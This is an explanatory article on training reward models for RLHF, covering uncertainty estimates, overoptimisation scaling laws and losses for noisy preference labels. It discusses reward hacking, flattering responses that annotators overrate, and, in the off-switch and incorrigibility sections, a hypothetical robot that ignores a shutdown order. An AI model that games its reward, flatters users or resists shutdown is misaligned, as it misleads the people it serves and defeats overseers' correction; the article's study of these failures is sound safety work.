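# Reward models that report their own uncertainty and learn from implicit or noisy feedback

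## How a reward model is trained, and what its single score leaves out

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, where a higher number means a better response. Developers train it on human judgments and then use it to train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a good poem, but most people can say which of two poems they prefer.

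Most reward models return only a single score. The score does not show whether the training data included thousands of similar responses or none, or whether the people who judged those responses agreed with each other. Most developers also train the model as if every judgment were deliberate and correct. Researchers have tried to address the first problem with reward models that attach a margin of error to the score, and the second with training methods that allow for mistaken labels or learn from behaviour such as copying an answer.

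### From comparisons to a score

The standard recipe has three steps, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces to OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT. Developers first take a language model that only continues text and teach it to answer questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they train the question-answering model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call the language model in this last step the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and another 31,000 prompts for the third.

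The second step uses preference pairs. An annotator sees two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. Some annotators give a finer rating, such as a position on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers usually reduce this to A or B before training. If both responses are wrong, the label records only which one the annotator preferred.

To turn such labels into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The model sets the chance that a person prefers A at

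P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 people in 100 would choose A. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

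Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the labels. For each pair the developer computes the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and changes the model's parameters to bring the average loss down. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The slope of the loss matters as well. A label for A pushes the gap wider with a force of 0.27, while a label for B pushes it narrower with a force of 0.73, and the two pushes balance exactly when 73 labels in 100 favour A. A surprising label therefore pulls harder than an expected one. That is what a learner should want from a correct label, and it is a nuisance when the label is a mistake.

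To build a reward model, developers start with a language model and add a small layer that converts its final internal state into one number. They usually train it with a single pass through the data, because more passes tend to cause overfitting.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives 12 − 11, which is still 1, so the probability and the loss don't change. Because the two responses in a pair always share a prompt, the added constant could even differ from one prompt to the next without affecting the fit. A score of 2 therefore has no fixed meaning on its own, and a low score doesn't indicate that the reward model is unsure.

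### How the policy uses the score

In the third step the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left to itself this process can carry the policy far from the sensible language model it started as, so developers usually charge for the distance. They maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y is a response from the policy π, and π_ref is a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this step. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become than it was under the reference model. The number β sets the price of moving.

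This objective has an exact solution, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) use as the starting point for *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the reference model produces two responses equally often, and their rewards differ by 1. If β is 1, the best policy produces the better-scoring response 2.7 times as often as the other. If β is 0.1, it does so about 22,000 times as often. The same gap stands for only a 73% preference among people, yet at the lower β the policy almost always produces the better-scoring response. An error in the gap would be amplified in the same way, so a policy can come to score well while its answers get worse. Lambert reports that many developers now switch off the penalty when they train models on reasoning problems, where a program can often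 check the answer and no learned reward model is involved.

Three procedures account for most uses of the score.

- **Proximal policy optimisation (PPO)** trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come at each token (a word or piece of a word). Tokens that led to more than the prediction become more likely and the others less so. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set proportion in one round.
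- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)**, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does without the value function. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, and each response's reward is standardised within that group: subtract the group's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Responses above the group average become more likely.
- **Best-of-N selection** leaves the policy's parameters alone. The policy writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the top one.

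GRPO standardises rewards within each group of responses, so small differences in score can affect training as much as large ones. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, and rewards of 2.50, 2.51, 2.52 and 2.53 become exactly the same values. Even if the reward model cannot reliably distinguish the second four responses, the policy learns from their ranking as strongly as it does from the ranking of the first four.

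### Two ways of not knowing

Statisticians divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant data, so more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the thing being predicted. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no amount of training lets a model predict the next toss with more than 50% accuracy.

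Both kinds of uncertainty occur in preference data. The uncertainty is epistemic when, for example, a reward model trained only on comparisons of English chat responses has to score two translations of a sonnet into Faroese. Faroese readers might agree at once on which is better, but the training data contains no comparisons of this kind. A few hundred of them could be enough to resolve the uncertainty.

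*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists this prompt from a real dataset among the cases on which annotators disagreed: "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One response gave 356 words of factors to consider, while the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Suppose that people who read both carefully split evenly between them. Asking another ten thousand annotators would make the 50% estimate more precise but wouldn't help predict what the next person will choose. This uncertainty is aleatoric, but only relative to what the reward model receives as input. If the input also showed which readers like short answers, part of the split would become predictable.

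The two can be separated with a standard formula, which *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty-aware reward models, sets out for preference labels. Imagine several reward models that fit the training data equally well, each with its own probability p that people prefer response A. The total variance of the label is the variance of p across the models, which is the epistemic part, plus the average of p(1 − p), which is the aleatoric part. With five invented models, the two prompts might look like this:

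| Pair | Probability of A under each model | Average | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faroese sonnet | 95%, 90%, 50%, 10%, 5% | 50% | 0.145 | 0.105 | 0.25 |
| Necklace | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The cases have the same averages and totals, so only the disagreement among the models distinguishes them. A developer who trains a single reward model can't see that disagreement. That model might return 95% or 5% for the sonnet, depending on accidents such as the random numbers that started its training, and either figure would look as reliable as a 95% backed by thousands of comparisons. It might also return 50%, which would make the unfamiliar prompt indistinguishable from the divisive one.

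Even with plentiful data, a gap of zero between two responses' scores can mean either that half the readers strongly favour A and half strongly favour B, or that everyone is indifferent. During policy training, the reward model scores each response separately on a scale with no fixed zero, so a single score doesn't even show how one response compares with another.

In practice, the reward gap between two responses often stays above zero when annotators disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in another, HelpSteer2, and trained reward models on both. One model, trained on the majority vote of HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 ratings rather than on Bradley-Terry choices, gave an average gap of 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where they agreed on a tie. The average gap was 1.22 where annotators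 diverged and 1.34 where they held strong and opposite preferences. The gap therefore reflects some of the disagreement, but for the average divisive pair it is about midway between a tie and a clear win, and for the most sharply contested pairs it is closer to a clear win. The study's Bradley-Terry models had the same problem.

Part of the cause is the practice of taking a majority vote before training, which gives a three-to-two split the same label as a unanimous vote. Hahami and colleagues also criticize the loss for treating a preference held with 51% confidence and one held with 99% as the same hard label. Zhang and colleagues tried keeping every annotator's vote instead. On MultiPref, this lowered the model's average predicted preference from 79% to 67% on pairs where annotators agreed on a preference, and from 66% to 58% on pairs they agreed were ties. The model became less confident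 overall but did not learn which pairs divided annotators.

Researchers also differ over where in the model the aleatoric part belongs, so "uncertain rewards" can mean different things in different papers. *RewardUQ* follows the more common convention, in which the sigmoid accounts for all the variation in people's choices and the true reward is one fixed number, about which the only uncertainty is epistemic. Other researchers let the reward itself vary, as a bell curve with a mean and a width, and a wide curve moves the predicted preference closer to 50%. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, recommends distinguishing between two kinds of reward model. Those that output a distribution capture aleatoric uncertainty, while Bayesian ones, which treat their parameters as uncertain, capture epistemic uncertainty and generally handle unfamiliar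 inputs better.

### Explicit, implicit and noisy feedback

So far we have assumed that someone compares two responses. Comparisons, star ratings and thumbs-up clicks are all explicit feedback, meaning judgments that people give on purpose. Explicit feedback is expensive to buy from annotators, and ordinary users rarely give it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users ever press thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

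Implicit feedback is behaviour from which a developer infers a user's judgment of an answer, such as copying it, clicking a link in it, rephrasing the question or closing the tab. Developers can log these actions at almost no cost and without interrupting anyone, but the inference can be wrong. As Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, a user may read a useful response and be satisfied with it without copying any of it.

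A label is noisy when it differs from what the person would judge on careful reflection, and explicit labels can be as noisy as implicit ones. For example, someone may deliberately give a thumbs-up to a fluent medical answer but would take it back on learning that the dosage was wrong. The standard pipeline also assumes that each person holds a preference and that the labelling task captures it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions this assumption. It argues that some labels reflect stable preferences, others reflect weak preferences that the task itself helped to shape, and some reflect no preference at all.

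Conflicting labels can come from noise or from legitimate disagreement, and a reward model receives both in the same form. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) separates them during data processing. It discards labels that are logically contradictory, but keeps cases where two annotators agree on the better response and one rates the other response "normal" while the other annotator rates it "bad". Evidence from Zhang and colleagues suggests that most conflict is legitimate, since more than 75% of the disagreements they examined involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt.

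Random and systematic labeling errors affect a reward model's apparent uncertainty differently. If one label in ten flips at random, a pair on which everyone truly agrees looks like a 90–10 split, and the best-fitting gap between the two scores is 2.2 however much data the developer collects. The errors then look like aleatoric uncertainty. But if hurried annotators reliably pick the longer response, their labels agree with one another, and the reward model learns to prefer length without showing either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.

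## Why errors in the score matter once a policy is trained on it

Training a policy on a reward model can go wrong even if the model's errors average out to zero. Training favours high-scoring responses, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrated it. Auctions have the same problem, since the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Economists call this the winner's curse, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to best-of-N selection.

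### Selection favours the least reliable scores

Suppose a policy writes sixteen responses to one prompt, all with a true quality of 0. Eight resemble the training data, and the reward model scores them with random, bell-shaped errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other eight are in an unfamiliar style, and their errors have a standard deviation of 2. The largest of eight draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.42, so the highest score averages about 0.7 among the familiar responses and about 2.8 among the unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar response gets the highest score of all sixteen about 97% of the time.

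This does no harm if all sixteen responses are equally good. But suppose the unfamiliar ones are one point worse. Their expected top score is still about 1.8, and one of them has the highest score of the sixteen about four times in five. A user who receives the highest-scoring response is then worse off, on average, than a user who receives one of the sixteen at random.

One correction is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from each score, a form of what researchers call pessimism. In the original example, where all sixteen are equally good, a multiple of 1.42 removes the unfamiliar responses' advantage exactly. It does so only if the reward model reports the right standard deviations:

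| Score used for selection | Expected top score, familiar | Expected top score, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Minus 1.42 × the true standard deviation | 0 | 0 |
| Minus 1.42 × 0.5 for every response | 0 | 2.1 |
| Minus 1.42 × the standard deviations, swapped between the groups | −2.1 | 2.1 |

The correction doesn't help if a reward model is equally confident about everything, and the gap doubles if the model is confident in the wrong places. Hahami and colleagues likewise require calibration before penalising variance. The right multiple also depends on how many responses compete. It rises from 1.42 with eight responses of each kind to about 2.3 with 64.

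An error that shifts every score by the same constant does no harm because it leaves the ranking unchanged (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026).

### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, occurs when further optimisation raises the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. Measuring it takes many judgments of true quality, which are expensive to buy from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judgments with the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they treated as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those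 labels and optimised a policy against each proxy using best-of-N selection or PPO.

As optimisation went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold curves well. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gain in gold reward is then

best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

PPO: d · (a − b · log d),

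where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. For best-of-N selection the gain peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at d = a/b, so beyond that point the user would do better with the policy's first answer. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it on N up to 60,000, and it held.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. More data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty had an effect like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though the researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

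Random error of the same size everywhere would not cause the decline. If quality and error follow independent bell curves with variances V and E, a response that scores s points above average is better than average by s · V/(V + E), on average. With V = 1, a score 3 points above average corresponds to an average true advantage of 2.4 when the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.6 when it has a standard deviation of 2. The score overstates the advantage, but a higher score still predicts a better response. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline instead to responses that drift away from the training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The uncertainty about such responses is epistemic, so a reward model could in principle flag it.

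*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward.

### When more optimisation hurts

Khalaf and colleagues describe four courses that true reward can take as optimisation increases: it can improve throughout, decline throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outcome of best-of-N selection depends on the very top of the ranking. At N = 64, nearly half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores, which barely affect a reward model's average accuracy. True quality can decline with N only if, somewhere in the ranking, higher-scoring responses are worse than lower-scoring ones.

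Gui and colleagues work out when this decline happens for several kinds of error. Independent bell-shaped errors of constant size never cause it. If the errors are occasionally enormous, an extreme score eventually carries no information, and quality returns to that of a random pick. If the errors are largest for the worst responses, quality can drop below a random pick even when every error is bell-shaped, as in the example where the unfamiliar responses were one point worse. In one simulation of this kind, quality declined even though the reward model ranked responses with 83% accuracy.

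They then looked for such failures among 13 real reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. With one model, Eurus-RM-7B, correctness was highest when choosing the best of N = 2 responses and had dropped about 6 percentage points by N = 32. Three others reduced correctness from the start, including InternLM2-7B, which lowered it by 17 points. Overoptimisation seems to be rare at this scale, but choosing among 32 responses is a light search, with a KL divergence of 2.5, compared with 10 in Gao and colleagues' longest test.

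The study also tested whether a wide spread among the highest scores predicts trouble, and found that it did worse than chance. Checking whether the top-scoring answers were correct worked very well, as did ordinary ranking accuracy. The spread of scores across responses therefore cannot replace an estimate of how reliable each score is.

Unlike picking the best of N responses, training changes a policy gradually, and the policy can get stuck. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy with one prompt. In the simplest case, training pushes each response up in proportion to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. If the average is 0.3, a mediocre response with reward 0.6 and probability 20% gets a push of 0.06, while an excellent one with reward 1 and probability 1% gets 0.007. The policy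 shifts toward the mediocre response and may stay there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response a low score would speed up learning.

By the same arithmetic, errors on improbable responses do little damage. This is guaranteed only when the responses' initial probability is exponentially small in the length of training, so unfamiliar responses can still be a threat. Shang and colleagues also built accuracy measures that weight each ranking error by its likely harm. These usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

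### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different responses. If true quality follows a bell curve, the best of n responses beats the average by at most √(2 log n) standard deviations. Data on 2M responses therefore cannot support a larger gain than finding the best of them, however strongly the policy is optimised. A KL budget of K imposes a similar limit, because it allows roughly as much selection as choosing among e^K responses. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks exploiting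 the proxy's errors.

The returns to data are small. Under the bare formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only 40%.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the best gold reward each could reach on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, log M 99.0%, the square root of M 80%, and M itself 57%. These results clearly rule out the two faster-growing formulas, but they barely distinguish the square root of log M from log M. For the larger proxies, the square root of log M fit better by a statistically significant margin.

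The researchers then added noise to the labels by having the gold model choose between responses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, instead of always preferring the better one. This changed 33.6% of the labels. The formula still explained about 95 to 96% of the variation for the two smaller proxies, although plain log M did slightly better for the smallest. Random mistakes evidently did not change the slow, logarithmic pattern. But this noise was mild, because Bradley-Terry choices go wrong mostly on pairs that are nearly equal, and the mistakes are not systematically biased. The study also used best-of-N selection and an idealised reweighting of sampled responses, without training a policy or using human labels.

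In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy for good outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. In their model, random behaviour and suitably limited agents are safe. The theorem concerns agents that treat their objective as fixed, and there is older research on agents that don't.

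### The stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the reward it receives as evidence about the true reward. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward works well on her training maps, but none of them contains lava, so she never thinks to penalise it. On a new map with lava, a robot that follows her reward literally may drive straight through it.

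The alternative is to ask which true rewards would have led Alice to write what she wrote. The researchers assume that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(c · V),

where V is the true reward that the robot would collect on the training maps by following the written one, and c reflects Alice's skill as a designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward. Since no training map has lava, a true reward that punishes lava explains Alice's choice as well as one that ignores it, and the robot remains uncertain about lava in particular.

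That uncertainty has no effect if the robot maximises expected reward, because averaging over many possible rewards is the same as using their mean. When the researchers instead had the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible rewards, it avoided the lava. Comparing those rewards required a common reference point, since rewards have no natural zero, and the typical behaviour on the training maps worked best. A robot that plans this way would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and a pessimistic reward model has the same drawback.

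Uncertainty can also make an agent accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot gives its plan a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case holds and stops only bad plans, letting the person decide is worth 6. It remains the best choice as long as the person errs less than 40% of the time. A robot that is certain of its plan's value gains nothing by letting the person decide, and does worse on average if the person might err.

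Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replies that this benefit disappears when the robot's own model is wrong. In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the robot compute +54 instead of −50. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person advises and ignores an order to shut down, because it calculates that the risky action is better in both cases. The disaster occurs 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5 points, which outweighs everything the person could gain. The robot is uncertain about which case holds, but not about the formula that contains the mistake.

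Carey notes that a wrong prior (the robot's initial probabilities) can cause the same failure. A shutdown command that bypasses the robot's calculations restores a positive expected value of 0.9, provided the robot cannot avoid the situations where the command works.

### Errors that all the data share

Reward models have the same weakness. A mistake that runs through all the labels, such as the hurried annotators' consistent preference for the longer response, doesn't show up as uncertainty. The experiments with gold models leave this problem out by design, and Gao and colleagues say that theirs do not capture any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. *Inverse Reward Design* likewise assumes that the designer's errors are not systematically biased.

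Suppose the reward model now scores all sixteen responses with a standard deviation of 0.5 and reports it correctly. Eight of the responses flatter the reader, and the annotators consistently rate flattery 3 points too high. Flattery is a realistic example, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update of April 2025. Subtracting 1.42 standard deviations lowers every score by 0.7, so the flattering responses keep their 3-point lead. More labels from the same annotators would shrink the standard deviation but not the lead.

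## Learning from wrong and conflicting preference labels

Many mistakes make labels contradict each other, unlike a bias that all annotators share. If developers know how often such mistakes happen, they can change the training loss to undo the average effect. But annotators also contradict each other when nobody has made a mistake, which makes this correction difficult.

### Where the errors come from

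The simplest errors happen when an annotator misreads a response or clicks the wrong button. People can also judge the same text differently on different occasions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* looked for such cases in PRISM, an international dataset of chatbot ratings. It found 44 in which one person had rated the same response to the same prompt twice, with scores between 15 and 90 points apart. The search kept only inconsistent ratings, so the count doesn't show how common they are.

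Annotators also differ in reliability. Some know the subject, some hurry, and a person's standards can drift over time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to limit this drift.

Error rates also depend on the prompt, which researchers call instance-dependent noise. For example, most people can tell which of two birthday messages is warmer, but few can tell which of two long proofs contains a gap.

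AI judges, language models that label pairs in place of people, add their own systematic errors. Pan, Yang and colleagues note in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) that these judges may favour long answers over correct ones.

Some noise comes from the labelling form. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes a dataset in which annotators could mark a text as too unclear to judge, and did so in 3,411 of 211,225 rows. If a form offers only "A" or "B", the label in each such case is close to random.

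### How many labels are wrong

Developers often start by measuring how much annotators agree. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.70 for a small group of PhD students who compared responses against written criteria. The researchers still removed 15% of the samples because the students could not reach a consensus.

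Annotators can agree closely because they share a bias. Missing data can also make them appear to disagree. In the emotion study, one annotator had named a main emotion for only 184 of 1,677 texts, and a substantial part of the apparent disagreement was linked to these missing labels.

Estimates of the error rate itself vary enormously. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put it at 20–40%, but counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors, on five public datasets:

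| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Cleanlab flags a label when it conflicts strongly enough with a classifier's prediction, so these figures are not error rates. The classifier may be wrong, or the label may record a sincere minority view. A classifier with no skill would contradict about half of a balanced set of correct labels, and the figure for SHP is not far below half.

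The data format could explain part of the difference. For the three datasets with low figures, Pan and colleagues use ratings of single responses, whereas HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses people preferred. A classifier that scores each response alone may flag a good response as mislabelled if it lost to a better one.

A low rate of flagged labels doesn't mean that people agree. Cleanlab flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, while Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 24% of the pairs in its successor, HelpSteer2.

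### What random flips do to the scores

Suppose 90% of people prefer response A to response B, and every label has a 20% chance of being reversed by accident. A label for A can come from someone who prefers A and records it correctly, or from someone who prefers B and slips. The share of labels for A is therefore

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these labels gives a reward gap of log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. Without the flips the gap would be log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. In general, if p is the true share who prefer A and ε is the flip rate, the share of labels for A is

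q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

As long as ε is below one half, the majority choice stays the majority choice. Random flips therefore leave the order of the two responses intact and shrink the gap between them. Stronger preferences shrink more:

| True preference for A | Labels for A after 20% flips | True gap | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
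| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The fitted gap cannot exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, however strong the preference. The gaps in the table shrink by different factors, so a developer cannot compensate for all of them with a single smaller KL penalty.

Instance-dependent noise makes the distortion worse. If 5% of labels are flipped on easy prompts and 30% on hard ones, the same 90% preference produces a reward gap of 1.82 on the easy prompts and 0.66 on the hard ones. The policy then has a much stronger incentive to improve its easy answers, even though people care equally about both.

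*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF with between 0% and 50% of the labels swapped. As in the analysis above, the noise affected the order of the scores, measured by accuracy, differently from the size of the average reward gap. The gap halved once 16% of labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 33% for the larger Gemma-2-2B. The formula above predicts halving at 19% for a pair with a 90% preference and at 25% for a nearly even pair. Models trained on noisier labels also relied more on length. With half of the labels swapped, which leaves no information about preferences, the correlation between score and length was 0.39, up from 0.16 with the original labels.

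In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how noise in graded labels affects a reward model. The model learns from ratings on a seven-level scale that runs from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better". Learned thresholds divide the possible reward gaps between two responses into seven intervals, one for each level. The probability of a rating at or below a given level is σ(ζ − gap), where ζ is the threshold at the top of that level. They trained the model on HelpSteer2 with corrupted labels and measured its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

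Moving labels by one level barely changed accuracy, which was 84.3% with the original labels and 84.6% when every label had moved. Each label was equally likely to move up or down, so the moves created little consistent bias, although Afsharrad and colleagues call them a systematic shift and credit the thresholds with absorbing it. A move of one level also never reverses a preference, since "slightly better" becomes either "better" or a tie.

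Replacing labels with random ones was more harmful. A random draw from seven levels reverses a stated preference only three times in seven, so the share of reversed labels is much lower than the share of replaced ones:

| Labels replaced at random | Preferences reversed | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% |

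Accuracy falls to near chance only when no information remains in the labels. The four-point drop at the lowest noise level may not be real, because the runs with one-level shifts ranged from 80.8% to 84.6% in no clear order. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, replacing a quarter of the labels had no effect. Reward models evidently tolerate considerable random error when they are tested on ranking two responses. But policy training also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which ranking tests do little to measure.

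### Correcting for a known flip rate

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives a loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO) that removes, on average, the effect of randomly flipped preference labels. DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the same formula also works for training a reward model.

Let a be the ordinary loss for the label "A is better" and b the ordinary loss for "B is better". The aim is a pair of corrected losses, L(A) and L(B), that average out to the loss the true label would have given:

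(1 − ε) · L(A) + ε · L(B) = a, if A is truly better

(1 − ε) · L(B) + ε · L(A) = b, if B is truly better.

These are two equations with two unknowns. Multiply the first by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtract, and the result is

L(A) = [(1 − ε) · a − ε · b] / (1 − 2ε).

With a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss is 1.33a − 0.33b, where a is the loss for the recorded label and b is the loss for the opposite label.

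Suppose A is truly better in a pair with a reward gap of 1, where the ordinary losses are 0.31 and 1.31. The corrected loss is −0.02 for a correct label and 1.65 for a flipped one. Since 80% of labels are correct, the average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, which equals the loss with clean labels. When one pair has many labels, the correction turns the observed 74% back into (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 90%, and the fitted gap returns to 2.20.

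The correction makes training noisier. Under the ordinary loss, the costs of the two possible labels differ by the reward gap. Under the corrected loss they differ by the gap divided by 1 − 2ε, so each accidental flip has a larger effect. The variance that flips add to the loss is

ε(1 − ε) · gap² / (1 − 2ε)²,

which is 0.44 times the squared gap at a flip rate of 20% and 6 times the squared gap at 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that training needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as it would with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as much at 20% and 25 times as much at 40%.

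The corrected loss also has no lower limit. Most preference datasets contain one label per pair, so a pair labelled "A" looks like 100% agreement. The correction converts this into (1 − 0.2)/0.6 = 133%, which no reward gap can match, so training can keep reducing the loss by widening the gap indefinitely. Under the ordinary loss, the push to widen the gap shrinks to zero as the gap grows, but under the corrected loss it never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33 here. A flexible model can therefore keep widening the gap on every training pair, including the mislabelled ones. Chowdhury and colleagues present the stronger push as an advantage because it points in the right direction on average. Their guarantees assume that the model's outputs stay within fixed bounds.

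Label smoothing is an older and more cautious technique. It also mixes the two losses, but adds them:

0.8a + 0.2b.

This loss has a lower limit, and on a pair with a single label it stops widening the gap at 1.39. That protects against memorising wrong labels but doesn't correct them. If 74% of the labels favour A, smoothing moves the target to 64%, further from the true 90%.

| Loss, with ε = 20% | Weight on recorded label | Weight on opposite label | Fitted gap when the true gap is 2.20 |
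|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Label smoothing | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.59 |
| Corrected | 1.33 | −0.33 | 2.20 |

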